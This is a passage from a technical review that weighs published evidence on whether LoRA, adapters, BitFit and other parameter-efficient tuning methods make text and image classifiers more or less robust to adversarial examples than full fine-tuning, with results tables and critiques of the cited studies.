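| OPT-2.7B | Without LoRA | 92.66 | 77.41 | 16.46 |
| OPT-2.7B | LoRA | 91.98 | 76.51 | 16.82 |

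Accuracy under attack never differed by more than a percentage point between LoRA and full fine-tuning, with LoRA doing better on two models and worse on one. T5-770M and OPT-1.3B differed by about 60 points under the same attack. The starting checkpoint also mattered within the T5 family. Flan-T5, a version of T5 that Google had already tuned on more than a thousand tasks, was easier to fool than ordinary T5 at most sizes. At three billion parameters, the attack success rate was 75% for Flan-T5 and 64% for T5.

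This is decent evidence that LoRA doesn't cause a large loss of robustness, but it can't rule out a difference of a few points. Yang and colleagues compare the two methods on only one dataset and don't report how much results varied across training runs. The attack also failed on more than four in five of the OPT models' correct answers, and a stronger attack might reveal a difference between the methods.

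Numerical precision may also confound the comparison. The scores for T5-770M and OPT-1.3B with LoRA are identical to those that Yang and colleagues report elsewhere in the same work for 8-bit models, and they don't state the precision of the models without LoRA. Precision probably matters little, since T5-770M scored between 15.4% and 17.3% under attack whether it ran at 16, 8 or 4 bits, but that gap of about two points is larger than any difference between tuning methods in the table.

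### Fixed adversarial test sets

Liu and colleagues tuned RoBERTa on ordinary training data and then tested it on AdvGLUE, the human-checked collection of adversarial examples. Its tasks are sentiment classification (SST-2), recognising questions with the same meaning (QQP), deciding whether a passage answers a question (QNLI), and deciding whether one text follows from another (RTE and MNLI). MNLI has a matched version and a mismatched one, whose texts come from genres absent from the training data. For RoBERTa-base, accuracy on the adversarial examples was:

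| Task | Full fine-tuning (%) | LoRA, rank 8 (%) | Prefix tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 34.62 | 39.18 | 43.91 |
| QQP | 39.48 | 39.74 | 42.30 |
| MNLI, matched | 31.48 | 27.27 | 23.14 |
| MNLI, mismatched | 30.04 | 19.75 | 24.69 |
| QNLI | 42.12 | 37.16 | 47.97 |
| RTE | 41.75 | 22.22 | 25.92 |
| Average | 36.58 | 30.89 | 34.66 |

Full fine-tuning scores 5.69 points higher than LoRA on average, but 57% of that gap comes from RTE, which has only 81 items. LoRA got 18 of them right and full fine-tuning about 34, a difference of 19.53 points, which adds 3.26 points to the gap when averaged over the six tasks. Without RTE, LoRA's deficit falls to 2.9 points and prefix tuning ranks first, with 36.4% against 35.5% for full fine-tuning. LoRA did better than full fine-tuning on SST-2, the task on which Han and colleagues found adapters more robust.

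RTE affects the averages even more for RoBERTa-large. They were 55.44% for full fine-tuning, 53.96% for LoRA and 55.31% for prefix tuning. Without RTE, they are 52.7%, 52.7% and 53.0%. The RoBERTa-large results therefore give no real reason to prefer one method, and LoRA's apparent deficit comes from about seven RTE items.

A gap of 16 items out of 81 is larger than the random choice of items would usually produce, so LoRA probably did handle the RTE examples worse in RoBERTa-base. The gap could still be specific to one training run. Liu and colleagues describe their results as averages over five seeds, but every LoRA score in the table corresponds to a whole number of correct answers, such as 18 of 81 on RTE or 58 of 148 on SST-2, which would be unusual for an average of five runs but expected from a single run. The fully tuned model's scores don't correspond to whole numbers of items, so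 the two columns may have been calculated differently.

AdvGLUE scores are also hard to interpret because the set contains examples chosen for having fooled other models. Random guessing would average 44.4%, since four of the six tasks have two possible answers and the two MNLI versions have three. Every RoBERTa-base model scored below that. A model that has learned a task poorly may therefore score higher on AdvGLUE because it has not learned the cues that the attacks exploit.

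Another experiment by Liu and colleagues suggests that this does happen. When they tuned only the top layer of RoBERTa-base, it averaged 76.77% on unaltered examples, compared with 88.73% for full fine-tuning, but its AdvGLUE average of 36.42% was almost the same as full fine-tuning's. Tuning the top three or six layers gave AdvGLUE averages of 31.81% and 32.29%. If robustness rose with the number of trained weights, as Liu and colleagues argue, tuning one layer should have given the lowest AdvGLUE average.

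Adversarial SQuAD gives clearer results. In SQuAD, a model reads a Wikipedia passage and marks the words that answer a question. The adversarial versions add misleading text to the passage, such as a sentence that resembles the question but concerns something else. Liu and colleagues used five such sets of about 1,000 to 10,000 items each. The table gives the share of answers that match exactly on ordinary SQuAD and on average over the five adversarial sets. AdaLoRA is a variant of LoRA that adjusts the rank of each update during training.

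| Method | Base, clean (%) | Base, adversarial (%) | Large, clean (%) | Large, adversarial (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 82.31 | 70.06 | 85.71 | 74.87 |
| AdaLoRA | 81.24 | 68.33 | 84.91 | 74.78 |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 77.78 | 66.73 | 82.34 | 71.11 |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 79.00 | 68.24 | 81.75 | 70.25 |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 78.41 | 67.21 | 82.01 | 70.96 |
| (IA)³ | 79.27 | 66.87 | 85.26 | 74.63 |
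| Prefix tuning | 78.97 | 64.93 | 82.86 | 72.81 |
| BitFit | 79.74 | 66.11 | 80.60 | 66.33 |

Full fine-tuning has the highest adversarial score at both sizes, so a developer who expects distracting text has some reason to choose it. But it also has the highest clean score, and most of its lead is already present on clean passages. In RoBERTa-base, rank-8 LoRA is 4.5 points behind full fine-tuning on clean passages and 3.3 behind on adversarial ones. In RoBERTa-large, it is 3.4 points behind on clean passages and 3.8 behind on adversarial ones. The LoRA models score lower mostly because they learned the task less well, and distractors lower their scores about as much as they lower those of the fully tuned models. In RoBERTa-large, AdaLoRA and (IA)³ nearly match full fine-tuning on both clean and adversarial passages.

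Raising LoRA's rank from 8 to 32 had no consistent effect at either size. The number of trained weights is generally a poor predictor of robustness, and their location in the model evidently matters more. Tuning only the top layer of RoBERTa-base updates about seven million weights, many more than a rank-8 LoRA, but gave just 41.23% on the adversarial sets.

Only BitFit looks less robust than its clean accuracy would suggest. On RoBERTa-large, its adversarial score is 82% of its clean score, compared with 87% for full fine-tuning. On RoBERTa-base, it had the lowest AdvGLUE average of any method, 28.21%. These results count against Li and colleagues' argument about weak features, which implies that a method that changes so few weights should be among the most robust.

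One result does fit Theorem 4. When Liu and colleagues tuned OPT-13B on 1,000 SQuAD examples, LoRA scored 1.2 points higher than full fine-tuning on clean passages but 0.9 points lower on adversarial ones. The margin is small, and their table of results contains errors. For one of the five sets, it lists lower scores for partial overlap with the correct answer than for exact matches, which is impossible because an exact match also overlaps completely.

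### The classification head

Raman and colleagues found that two versions of full fine-tuning can differ more in robustness than full fine-tuning and LoRA do in any of these averages. The usual version adds a classification head with random initial weights to RoBERTa, made up of a dense 768 by 768 layer and an output layer, and trains it together with the rest of the model. Their fill-in-the-blank version needs no such head, because the model predicts a word that stands for the class. They used four prompts per task, such as "The answer is ___", and averaged the scores.

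On BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions about a passage, accuracy under the TextFooler attack rose from 28.2% with the standard head to 42.9% with the prompts. On SST-2 it rose from 40.2% to 46.9%. The average gain over three datasets and four attacks was about 8 points. Clean accuracy barely changed, from 80.6% to 82.0% on BoolQ and from 93.6% to 93.9% on SST-2. The prompted models were still more robust when Raman and colleagues varied the amount of training data to match the models' clean accuracy.

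Further experiments show where the gain comes from. All these models were fully fine-tuned, and the figures are their accuracies under TextFooler. The AG News task is to sort news items into four topics.

| Version | BoolQ (%) | AG News (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard head | 28.2 | 42.8 |
| Head without the dense layer | 37.4 | 46.7 |
| Linear probing first, no dense layer | 37.5 | 46.5 |
| Linear probing first, with the dense layer | 33.9 | 44.2 |
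| One prompt | 35.9 | 48.6 |
| Four prompts | 42.9 | 51.4 |
| Four prompts, answer words replaced by names | 42.1 | 50.3 |

Most of the improvement from using a single prompt on AG News, and all of it on BoolQ, comes from removing the dense layer. Raman and colleagues suggest that training through randomly initialised weights distorts the pretrained features. The further gain on BoolQ comes from averaging over four prompts, which makes attacks harder because a swap has to change the combined score. The wording hardly matters. Names such as "jack" and "john" worked nearly as well as "true" and "false", and the nonsense prompt "Ruby emerald ___" gave 36.8% on BoolQ, about the same as sensible prompts.

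Raman and colleagues also attribute the prompt's advantage to the similarity between filling a blank and RoBERTa's pretraining task. As evidence, they report that the advantage disappeared when they trained the same network from random weights, with the prompt scoring 11.7% on BoolQ and the standard head 14.8%. This shows that the advantage depends on pretraining, but not that the similarity of the tasks is the reason. The advantage could also come from avoiding a random head that distorts pretrained features, and it would still disappear in a network that has no such features. The similarity seems to add nothing on BoolQ, where a single prompt did no better than a smaller head.

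Comparisons of tuning methods are therefore fair only if all the models have the same head. The head might also favour parameter-efficient tuning. If the damage comes from the head's random initial weights distorting pretrained features early in training, freezing the backbone should prevent some of it. That would fit Han and colleagues' result with adapters, but it is a guess, because Raman and colleagues didn't test any parameter-efficient method. Experiments on images have examined how the head's initial weights affect a robust backbone.

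The classification head seems to matter less in larger models. Yang and colleagues compared OPT models that generate the word "positive" or "negative" with OPT models that have a classification head. In the models with 125 million parameters, the head raised the attack success rate from 23.0% to 31.5%. From 1.3 billion parameters upwards, the difference was never more than 1.5 percentage points. Part of the effect in small models may be an artefact of the attack. Yang and colleagues note that the attack finds a damaging direction more easily when the last layer is a simple classifier.

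### Attacks that change the right answer

All the results from fresh attacks depend on the assumption that the altered text keeps its original label. Some examples printed by Yang and colleagues make this doubtful. One asks whether two sentences about a road crew mean the same thing. After the attack, one crew is installing "drains" and preparing an "avenue", while the other is installing a "septic" and repaving a "highway", so "no" is arguably now the correct answer. In another example, the original label still fits. "Waitress messed up 2 orders" became "Waitress eventhough up 2 orders", which is clumsy, but the restaurant review it appears in is still obviously negative.

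Raman and colleagues asked machine-learning graduate students to label 250 BoolQ items. Of these, 83 were unaltered and 167 were successful TextFooler attacks on a prompted model that had also undergone adversarial training. The students' accuracy was 11 points lower on the attacked items, and their average confidence was 75%, compared with 90% on the unaltered ones. Raman and colleagues estimate that 47% of the attacks either were easy to detect or failed to preserve the label.

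The fall in human accuracy allows a rough correction for invalid attacks. Suppose 11% of successful attacks on BoolQ change the right answer and so shouldn't count as errors. TextFooler reduced the accuracy of the model with the standard head by 52.4 points, from 80.6% to 28.2%. Adding back 11% of that loss raises its robust accuracy to 34.0%. The same correction raises the prompted model from 42.9% to 47.2%. The gap between them shrinks only from 14.7 points to 13.2, so invalid attacks can't explain the prompt's advantage.

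The correction assumes the same rate of invalid attacks for both models. But a more robust model may force the attacker to change the text more heavily, so a larger share of the successful attacks on it would be invalid and its true robustness would be even higher. This would matter little for a gap of 14 points, but it could easily reverse a gap of less than a point, such as those between LoRA and full fine-tuning in Yang and colleagues' experiments.

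Fixed sets are less prone to this problem. For example, the distractors in Adversarial SQuAD are meant to leave the correct answer in the passage.

### The ranking on text

Few studies directly compare parameter-efficient and full fine-tuning on recent models. Cohen, Simai and Shaham (2026), in *Small Data, Big Noise*, cite a 2025 evaluation by More as finding LoRA more robust than full fine-tuning to both textual noise and adversarial attacks. Their own opening experiment did not include a fully fine-tuned model. They trained adapters, BitFit and LoRA on clean examples from Banking77, a set of bank customers' questions, and tested them on questions with randomly swapped words. Accuracy dropped steeply for all three with fewer than 1,000 training examples. Random swaps are a much weaker test than an attack, but the result suggests that the amount of training data could matter more than the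 choice among these methods.

Other work attacks parameter-efficient models mainly to defend them. *On Robust Prefix-Tuning for Text Classification* (Yang and Liu, 2022) reports that ordinary prefix tuning lacks robustness to text attacks, and *Adapters Mixup* (2024) runs six attacks on BERT and RoBERTa models with adapters. Evidence that such models are fragile doesn't establish that they are more fragile than fully tuned ones, which also lose much of their accuracy under attack.

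The evidence from text tasks doesn't support a general ranking of full fine-tuning and LoRA. Full fine-tuning is modestly better at answering questions about passages with distractors, mostly because its ordinary accuracy is higher. For classification under newly generated attacks, the best-documented comparison is a tie, and the result favouring adapters comes from a single graph comparing models trained with different recipes. BitFit is probably the least robust of the common methods, though that conclusion depends on fixed test sets from a single research group.

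These findings may not carry over to current language models. BERT, RoBERTa, T5 and OPT all date from 2022 or earlier, and they were tested on producing a class label or a short answer, while developers now mostly use LoRA on models that generate free text. For text classifiers like those in these experiments, the choice between LoRA and full fine-tuning can reasonably depend on memory and clean accuracy. A developer who wants more robustness without a dedicated defence would probably gain more by trying a different pretrained model or, if the model is small, by removing the random dense layer from the head.

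## Attacks on image classifiers tuned without a defence

Tuning methods can be compared more closely on image classifiers than on text classifiers, because an attacker can compute gradients with respect to the pixels and the attack budget sets an exact limit on how much each pixel can change. Li and colleagues have made the fullest comparison, attacking models throughout tuning instead of only at the end. The tuning method affected robustness during tuning but seemed to matter much less for the finished model.

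### Robustness during tuning

Li and colleagues started from a base-size vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21k (14 million labelled images) and adapted it by seven methods, from linear probing to full fine-tuning. They attacked models on five datasets: CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (tiny pictures in 10 and 100 classes), Caltech-256 (photographs in 256 classes), CUB-200 (200 bird species) and Stanford Dogs (120 breeds). The attack was 15 steps of PGD with a budget of 1/255. They ran it every 50 training steps up to step 700 and less often after that, about 2,100 evaluations in all. They tuned 231 models, including some used only to test natural changes of style, such as from photographs to sketches.

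On Caltech-256, robust accuracy first rose with clean accuracy, reaching about 25% near step 400. It then fell steadily to about 10%, while clean accuracy reached about 90% within 1,000 steps. Full fine-tuning, LoRA, adapters and BitFit all followed this pattern, though robust accuracy fell slightly more slowly with LoRA and adapters.

Li and colleagues think that a model first learns to apply its pretrained features to the new task, and later gains its last points of accuracy from patterns that are predictive but fragile. This fits the weak-feature model's prediction that robustness eventually falls as clean accuracy rises, whatever the tuning method. The experiment doesn't show which features the models use, so the explanation remains a hypothesis. The fall in robustness is probably real. Models grow more confident during training, and very confident models can have gradients so small that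 PGD makes little progress. That would make the finished models look more robust than they are, so it can't explain a decline.

The decline in robust accuracy varied with the task. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy stayed fairly stable while clean accuracy gained its last two points. On Caltech-256, CUB-200 and Stanford Dogs, robust accuracy dropped sharply as clean accuracy gained its last ten points. Li and colleagues suggest that telling 200 bird species apart forces a model to rely on finer, more fragile details. On tasks like these, a developer could keep some robustness to very small alterations by stopping training early, but would lose several points of clean accuracy. A test on Places365, which has about 1.8 million images of scenes, was uninformative because the models reached only about 50% clean accuracy and less than 5% robust accuracy.

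### The area under the frontier

To compare the methods, Li and colleagues plot clean accuracy against robust accuracy for every evaluated stage of training. They keep only the Pareto frontier, the points that no other point beats on both measures. They then extend both ends of the frontier and compute the area it encloses. A larger area means a better balance between clean and robust accuracy.

Suppose a model passes through a stage with 80% clean and 25% robust accuracy and ends at 90% and 10%. With a straight line between the two points, the area is

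0.10 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.85 ≈ 0.22.

A second model ends at the same place but had 35% robust accuracy when its clean accuracy was 80%. Its area is

0.10 × 0.90 + 0.25 × 0.85 ≈ 0.30.

The second model scores over a third higher, even though both are equally vulnerable at the end of training. The area therefore depends heavily on the peak, which may come long before training would normally stop.

The table gives the areas, along with the approximate share of the model's weights that each method trains.

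| Method | Weights trained (%) | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Caltech-256 | CUB-200 | Stanford Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BitFit | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Compacter | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| LoRA | 1.19 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| (IA)³ | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| Full fine-tuning | 100 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
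| Adapters | 2.03 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Linear probing | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

Full fine-tuning and linear probing are below the seven-method average on all five datasets, and Li and colleagues write that both do poorly on every one. But full fine-tuning beats LoRA and adapters on Caltech-256, beats Compacter and (IA)³ on CIFAR-10, and has a slightly higher average over the five datasets than adapters do. These results give no reason to prefer adapters to full fine-tuning.

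The summary also says that methods acting in or around the attention layers have the best balance, and that "peripheral" updates, including BitFit, do worse. The table doesn't support this. BitFit is first on both CIFAR datasets and only 0.01 behind Compacter on the other three, which gives it the highest average. Adapters, which act next to attention, are near the bottom. The summary also puts Compacter 57.5% above the average on Caltech-256, but the areas in the table give 24%. The 57.5% figure is Compacter's lead on Stanford Dogs.

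Many of the gaps are too small to interpret. On Stanford Dogs, five of the seven methods lie between 0.05 and 0.08, and the areas are rounded to two decimals. The 231 models work out to three for each combination of method and training set, which suggests three runs of each, but the table doesn't show how much the runs varied. The clearest difference is BitFit's lead on CIFAR-10, with an area of 0.21 against 0.14 for LoRA and 0.11 for full fine-tuning.

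BitFit's success here and its poor results on adversarial text come from different measurements. The text scores are for finished models, while BitFit's large areas are partly due to a high peak. Li and colleagues conclude that methods like BitFit reach higher peaks and then lose robustness faster.

The number of trained weights doesn't explain the results either. In a supplementary experiment, Li and colleagues varied the LoRA rank from 1 to 20 and varied the factor by which adapters shrink a vector between 4 and 32. They also compared updates to the attention layers with updates to the feed-forward layers. None of these choices was consistently related to the finished models' robustness. Robust accuracy was low throughout and varied little, which is why they tracked it during training. These findings are probably their most useful for a developer who trains to convergence, since they imply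 that changing the size or position of a LoRA update or an adapter won't make an undefended classifier robust.

Full fine-tuning was most accurate under the natural changes of style, at about 73% compared with 61% for linear probing. A model's robustness to an unfamiliar drawing style is therefore poor evidence of its robustness to attacks.

### Small training sets

Ruan and colleagues used less training data, with only 1,000 images per task. The benchmark, VTAB-1K, has 19 tasks: seven "natural" ones with everyday photographs, four "specialised" ones with images such as satellite pictures, and the eight "structured" ones described earlier. They tuned a base-size vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21k and attacked 500 test images per task, using five-step PGD with a budget of 0.01. They did not test full fine-tuning, so their results compare only methods that keep the backbone frozen.

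In the table, "serial adapters" are adapters placed after both the attention and the feed-forward layer, and "prompts" are 20 trained vectors added before the first block.

| Method | Natural, clean (%) | Natural, PGD (%) | Specialised, clean (%) | Specialised, PGD (%) | Structured, clean (%) | Structured, PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probing | 70.43 | 33.83 | 72.25 | 39.55 | 35.90 | 5.13 |
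| Prompts | 70.83 | 34.74 | 72.60 | 40.90 | 43.08 | 9.25 |
| Serial adapters | 78.54 | 41.34 | 73.85 | 40.45 | 54.50 | 17.98 |
| AdaptFormer | 79.00 | 43.17 | 73.65 | 37.35 | 57.25 | 17.18 |
| LoRA | 79.26 | 42.29 | 72.75 | 40.30 | 55.10 | 18.93 |

Linear probing has the smallest drop in accuracy only on the structured tasks, although Ruan and colleagues favour it for its small drops. It loses more points than AdaptFormer and prompts on natural images, and more than prompts and LoRA on specialised images. LoRA classifies more attacked images correctly than linear probing in all three groups, although its lead on specialised images is less than a point.

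The specialised tasks allow the fairest comparison because all five methods have nearly the same clean accuracy on them. Under attack, four of the methods score between 39.55% and 40.90%. The group has 2,000 test images, so differences of about one percentage point could easily be chance, and only AdaptFormer's lower score of 37.35% stands out.

Even AdaptFormer's deficit may be an artefact of a weak attack. For every method, the single-step FGSM attack reduced accuracy on these same tasks further than PGD did, to between 34.45% and 36.10%. A five-step search with the same budget should do at least as well as one step, so this PGD attack evidently missed alterations that FGSM found. Under FGSM, AdaptFormer is within 1.7 points of the best method, and prompts fall from first place to fourth. The true robust accuracies must be lower than the PGD figures, and a stronger attack could change the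 order again.

Ruan and colleagues also varied the size of each method, and the conclusion again depends on the measure. As the number of prompts grew from 10 to 200, robust accuracy rose from 20.69% to 28.99%, the widest range of any method, and clean accuracy rose from 54.61% to 64.24%. The accuracy drop hardly changed, so they describe prompts as the least sensitive to size. Widening the serial adapters from 4 to 64 had the opposite effect, reducing robust accuracy from 31.92% to 25.82% and clean accuracy from 69.28% to 59.48%. For LoRA, robust accuracy stayed between 29.31% and 33.55% at ranks from 4 to 64. For both prompts and serial adapters, robust accuracy moved in the same direction as clean accuracy.

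### The small budgets

Both comparisons use weak attacks, with budgets well below the 8/255 usual in work on defences. At 8/255, classifiers trained without a defence have nearly zero robust accuracy however they are tuned, as Hua and colleagues note of non-robust models generally. Much smaller changes can have the same effect. In *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025) trained a classification layer on a frozen DINOv2, a vision transformer that Meta pretrained without labels. An attack with a typical change of about 2.6 brightness levels per pixel, out of 255, reduced its accuracy from 96.3% to 0.0%.

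The tuning methods therefore differ only when the attack is strong enough to cause errors but too weak to fool every model, which is a narrow range. These differences could matter in an application where an attacker can change the image only very slightly, but they give no reason to expect any of the methods to withstand an ordinary white-box attack. No one seems to have repeated either comparison with AutoAttack, which would probably lower the scores reported by Ruan and colleagues in particular.

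### Attacks transferred between tuning methods

Ruan and colleagues also ran transfer attacks between every pair of their methods. The table gives average accuracy over the 19 tasks. Each row is a model under attack, and each column after the first two is the model used to compute the attack.

| Model under attack | No attack (%) | Linear probing (%) | Prompts (%) | Serial adapters (%) | AdaptFormer (%) | LoRA (%) |
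|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probing | 56.27 | 22.95 | 29.87 | 36.66 | 32.29 | 37.27 |
| Prompts | 59.52 | 37.06 | 25.31 | 43.25 | 39.85 | 44.27 |
| Serial adapters | 67.43 | 52.84 | 52.44 | 31.32 | 40.05 | 49.98 |
| AdaptFormer | 68.72 | 49.81 | 49.85 | 40.71 | 31.00 | 49.41 |
| LoRA | 67.72 | 53.07 | 53.04 | 49.14 | 47.75 | 32.03 |

Attacks transfer best between models whose encoders have changed in similar ways. An attack computed on serial adapters lowers AdaptFormer's accuracy by 28 points but LoRA's by only 19. An attack computed on prompts lowers linear probing's accuracy by 26 points, nearly 80% of the drop from a direct attack, presumably because the prompts' 20 extra vectors barely change what the backbone computes.

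LoRA has the highest average accuracy, 50.75%, under attacks computed on models tuned with the other four methods. The attack computed on the linear-probing model is especially relevant, because that model is the public backbone with a new final layer. It lowers LoRA's accuracy by 15 points, compared with 36 for a direct attack. Stronger attacks on the backbone show that keeping the LoRA weights secret often doesn't protect a model as well as this difference suggests.

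### Attacks computed on the public backbone

Pulfer and colleagues designed an attack that needs no knowledge of the task. It uses 50 steps of PGD to push an image's features as far as possible from their original direction, and it computes those features on the public backbone alone. They tried it on three backbones pretrained without labels (DINOv2, MAE and MSN), each of which they had also tuned on ImageNet, once with rank-8 LoRA on the query and value matrices and once in full. The test images came from ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes. Accuracy under attack was:

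| Backbone | Frozen, new final layer (%) | LoRA (%) | Full fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.2 | 10.4 | 92.4 |
| MAE | 6.2 | 15.6 | 87.3 |
| MSN | 9.9 | 14.0 | 84.5 |

When Pulfer and colleagues computed the attack on the backbone together with a trained classification layer, LoRA models scored 5–6% and fully tuned ones 76–92%. No other experiment on undefended image classifiers shows such a large advantage for full fine-tuning. This is probably because LoRA leaves the features close to those of the public model, so an alteration that disrupts the public model also disrupts the LoRA model, while full fine-tuning on more than a million images moves the features further away. An attacker with the tuned weights could compute a new attack on them directly, so this advantage isn't robustness in the usual sense.

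The advantage also depends on how the attacker uses the backbone. In *Downstream Transfer Attack*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2024) designed an attack to keep working after the backbone is tuned. It first distorts the output of the first block. If the altered tokens remain too similar to the originals, it searches the middle and late blocks for the four that are easiest to distort and attacks those together. They tested it with a budget of 10/255 on base-size vision transformers pretrained in three ways, each tuned to ten datasets. They compared it with two older attacks, PAP and NRDM. PAP adds the same pattern to every image, and NRDM distorts the features of one fixed block. The table gives the share of all test images that the tuned models misclassified, including images they would have got wrong without an attack.

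| Attack on the backbone | Full fine-tuning (%) | LoRA (%) | AdaptFormer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAP | 50.72 | 63.22 | 66.50 |
| NRDM | 82.49 | 85.81 | 92.53 |
| Downstream Transfer Attack | 93.11 | 95.22 | 95.32 |

Full fine-tuning is more robust under all three attacks, but its lead over LoRA shrinks from 12.5 points under the weakest attack to 2.1 under the strongest. Almost 90% of the 2.1-point gap comes from the DINO backbone on two of the ten datasets, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. With the backbone pretrained on labels, attacks succeeded slightly more often against the fully tuned models (96.44%) than against the LoRA models (95.78%). In a separate test with a robustly pretrained backbone, all the attacks succeeded much less often, and the success rate was almost 10 points higher for LoRA than for full fine-tuning.

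Fully tuned models got most attacked images right in one study and almost none in the other. Several differences between the studies could explain this. Zheng and colleagues allowed each pixel to change nearly four times as much as was typical in Pulfer and colleagues' attack, and they attacked inner blocks instead of the final features. Most of their datasets were also much smaller than ImageNet, so full fine-tuning probably moved the weights less. Neither study varied these factors one at a time, so it isn't clear which matters most.

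*With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2025), which reports a larger experiment, suggests that the choice of attack matters a lot. The researchers tuned 352 models from 21 public backbones, mostly convolutional networks, on four datasets. They compared full fine-tuning with training only one or three new classification layers, and did not test LoRA or adapters. Attacks computed on a substitute model, which the attacker tunes from the same backbone, were nearly as effective as direct attacks against models with a frozen backbone, but much less effective against fully tuned models. Whether the target had been fully tuned mattered more than its training data or the number of new layers.

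Attacks on the backbone's features were highly effective against both groups. An attacker may therefore do better by attacking the public backbone than by guessing how the developer tuned it, and full fine-tuning does not reliably stop such an attack.

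## Whether a frozen backbone keeps robustness from pretraining

Most of the image classifiers compared so far started from ordinary backbones, which have almost no robustness to preserve. A robustly pretrained backbone does have some, but tuning can destroy it. Linear probing keeps a good part of this robustness when the new task resembles the pretraining data, but LoRA, adapters and prompts mostly don't. These three methods leave the pretrained weights unchanged but alter the features the network computes.

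### Retraining only the last layers

In *Adversarially robust transfer learning*, Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues (2019) started with a convolutional network adversarially trained on CIFAR-10. They divided it into 17 blocks, reset the last few to random weights and retrained only those on unaltered images, then repeated this with more and more blocks. When they retrained only the final layers, robust accuracy under 20-step PGD with a budget of 8/255 stayed at or slightly above the original 45.84%. It dropped suddenly as they retrained more blocks. The robustness evidently depends on the features that reach the final layers, not on those layers themselves.

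A frozen backbone loses more robustness when it is moved to a new task. With a frozen backbone robustly trained on CIFAR-100 and a new final layer trained on unaltered CIFAR-10 images, robust accuracy was 17.70% and clean accuracy was 72.05%. With an ordinary backbone, robust accuracy was 0.00% and clean accuracy was 83.05%. Robustness transferred better between similar tasks. A backbone robustly trained on half the classes of CIFAR-100 gave 25.16% robust accuracy on those classes and 15.86% on the other half.

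Direct adversarial training gives much more robustness than a frozen robust backbone when data are plentiful. With a budget of 5/255, a robust ImageNet backbone reached 22.66% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, while a network of the same design trained adversarially on CIFAR-10 reached 53.11%. But with very few images per class, the frozen backbone did better on both clean and attacked images, and it needed about a third of the computation.

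Shafahi and colleagues also found that an ordinary backbone can falsely appear robust. When they put five hidden layers on top of a frozen ordinary backbone, robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 under PGD rose from 0.00% to 6.61%. It fell back to 0.00% under an attack with a different loss function, which isn't affected by vanishing gradients in the same way. Classifiers on the robust backbone stayed robust under that attack.

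### Preserving robustness under full fine-tuning

Freezing isn't the only way to protect the features. Shafahi and colleagues also trained every weight on unaltered images while adding a penalty to the loss,

λ ‖z(x) − z₀(x)‖,

where z₀(x) is the feature vector that the original robust backbone computes for an image x, and z(x) is the vector that the tuned model computes. The larger λ is, the more closely the tuned features must match the originals. The results for moving from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 were:

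| Penalty weight λ | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0000001 | 89.07 | 0.61 |
| 0.001 | 86.15 | 4.70 |
| 0.005 | 79.35 | 17.61 |
| 0.1 | 73.39 | 18.62 |
| Frozen backbone, new final layer | 72.05 | 17.70 |

Full fine-tuning with almost no penalty erased nearly all the robustness. With a penalty weight of λ = 0.005, it matched the frozen backbone's robust accuracy and had seven points higher clean accuracy. The comparison isn't exact because only the frozen model used data augmentation, but it suggests that the weights can change without losing robustness as long as the features are preserved.

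The penalty worked less well when the tuning was adversarial. In *TWINS*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023) applied a similar penalty while adversarially training every weight of a robust ResNet-50, a common convolutional network. It did not improve robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and lowered it on Caltech-256, perhaps because it kept the features too close to the originals for the model to learn the new task.

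Liu and colleagues' (2023) own method, TWINS, preserves much less of the backbone. Batch-normalisation layers rescale activations using a mean and a standard deviation. TWINS sends half of each training batch through a copy of the network that uses the values from pretraining, and the other half through a copy that computes new ones. The copies share all their other weights, and only the second is used after training. TWINS raised average accuracy under AutoAttack by 1.2 points over five datasets compared with plain adversarial training, though it didn't help on Caltech-256 or CUB-200. When Liu and colleagues replaced the pretrained values with zeros and ones, accuracy fell, but on some datasets it was still higher than under plain adversarial training. Part of the gain therefore comes from better optimisation rather than preserved robustness.

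*AutoLoRa* (Xu, Zhang and Kankanhalli, 2023) is another form of full fine-tuning, despite its name. Xu et al. noticed that the gradients for unaltered and attacked images often point in very different directions, so they train a LoRA branch on the unaltered images and the whole backbone on the attacked ones. They use the branch's predictions as an additional target for the backbone and discard the branch after training. Accuracy under AutoAttack was about 1.2 points higher than with TWINS, averaged over six datasets.

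The starting model mattered far more than either refinement. On a dataset of textures, *AutoLoRa* reached 9.6% robust accuracy from an ordinary ResNet-18, 24.4% from one pretrained against very weak attacks (1/255), and 27.6% from one pretrained against stronger attacks (8/255). Pretraining against the weak attacks therefore gave most of the benefit.

### What each tuning method inherits

Hua and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether freezing preserves robustness. They used a base-size vision transformer (ViT) and Swin, a transformer that computes attention within local windows of the image. Both were robustly pretrained on ImageNet with a budget of 4/255. They tuned each model on unaltered images with six methods, then attacked each tuned version with ten-step PGD at 8/255. Since this tuning does not make a model robust, any remaining robustness must come mainly from pretraining.

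| Method | CIFAR-10, ViT (%) | CIFAR-10, Swin (%) | Caltech-256, ViT (%) | Caltech-256, Swin (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 9.57 | 0.92 | 6.41 | 0.16 |
| Adapters | 8.15 | 4.26 | 9.65 | 3.90 |
| LoRA | 21.58 | 13.51 | 6.49 | 1.49 |
| BitFit | 9.35 | 7.06 | 4.09 | 0.79 |
| Deep visual prompts | 10.22 | 14.62 | 8.96 | 11.50 |
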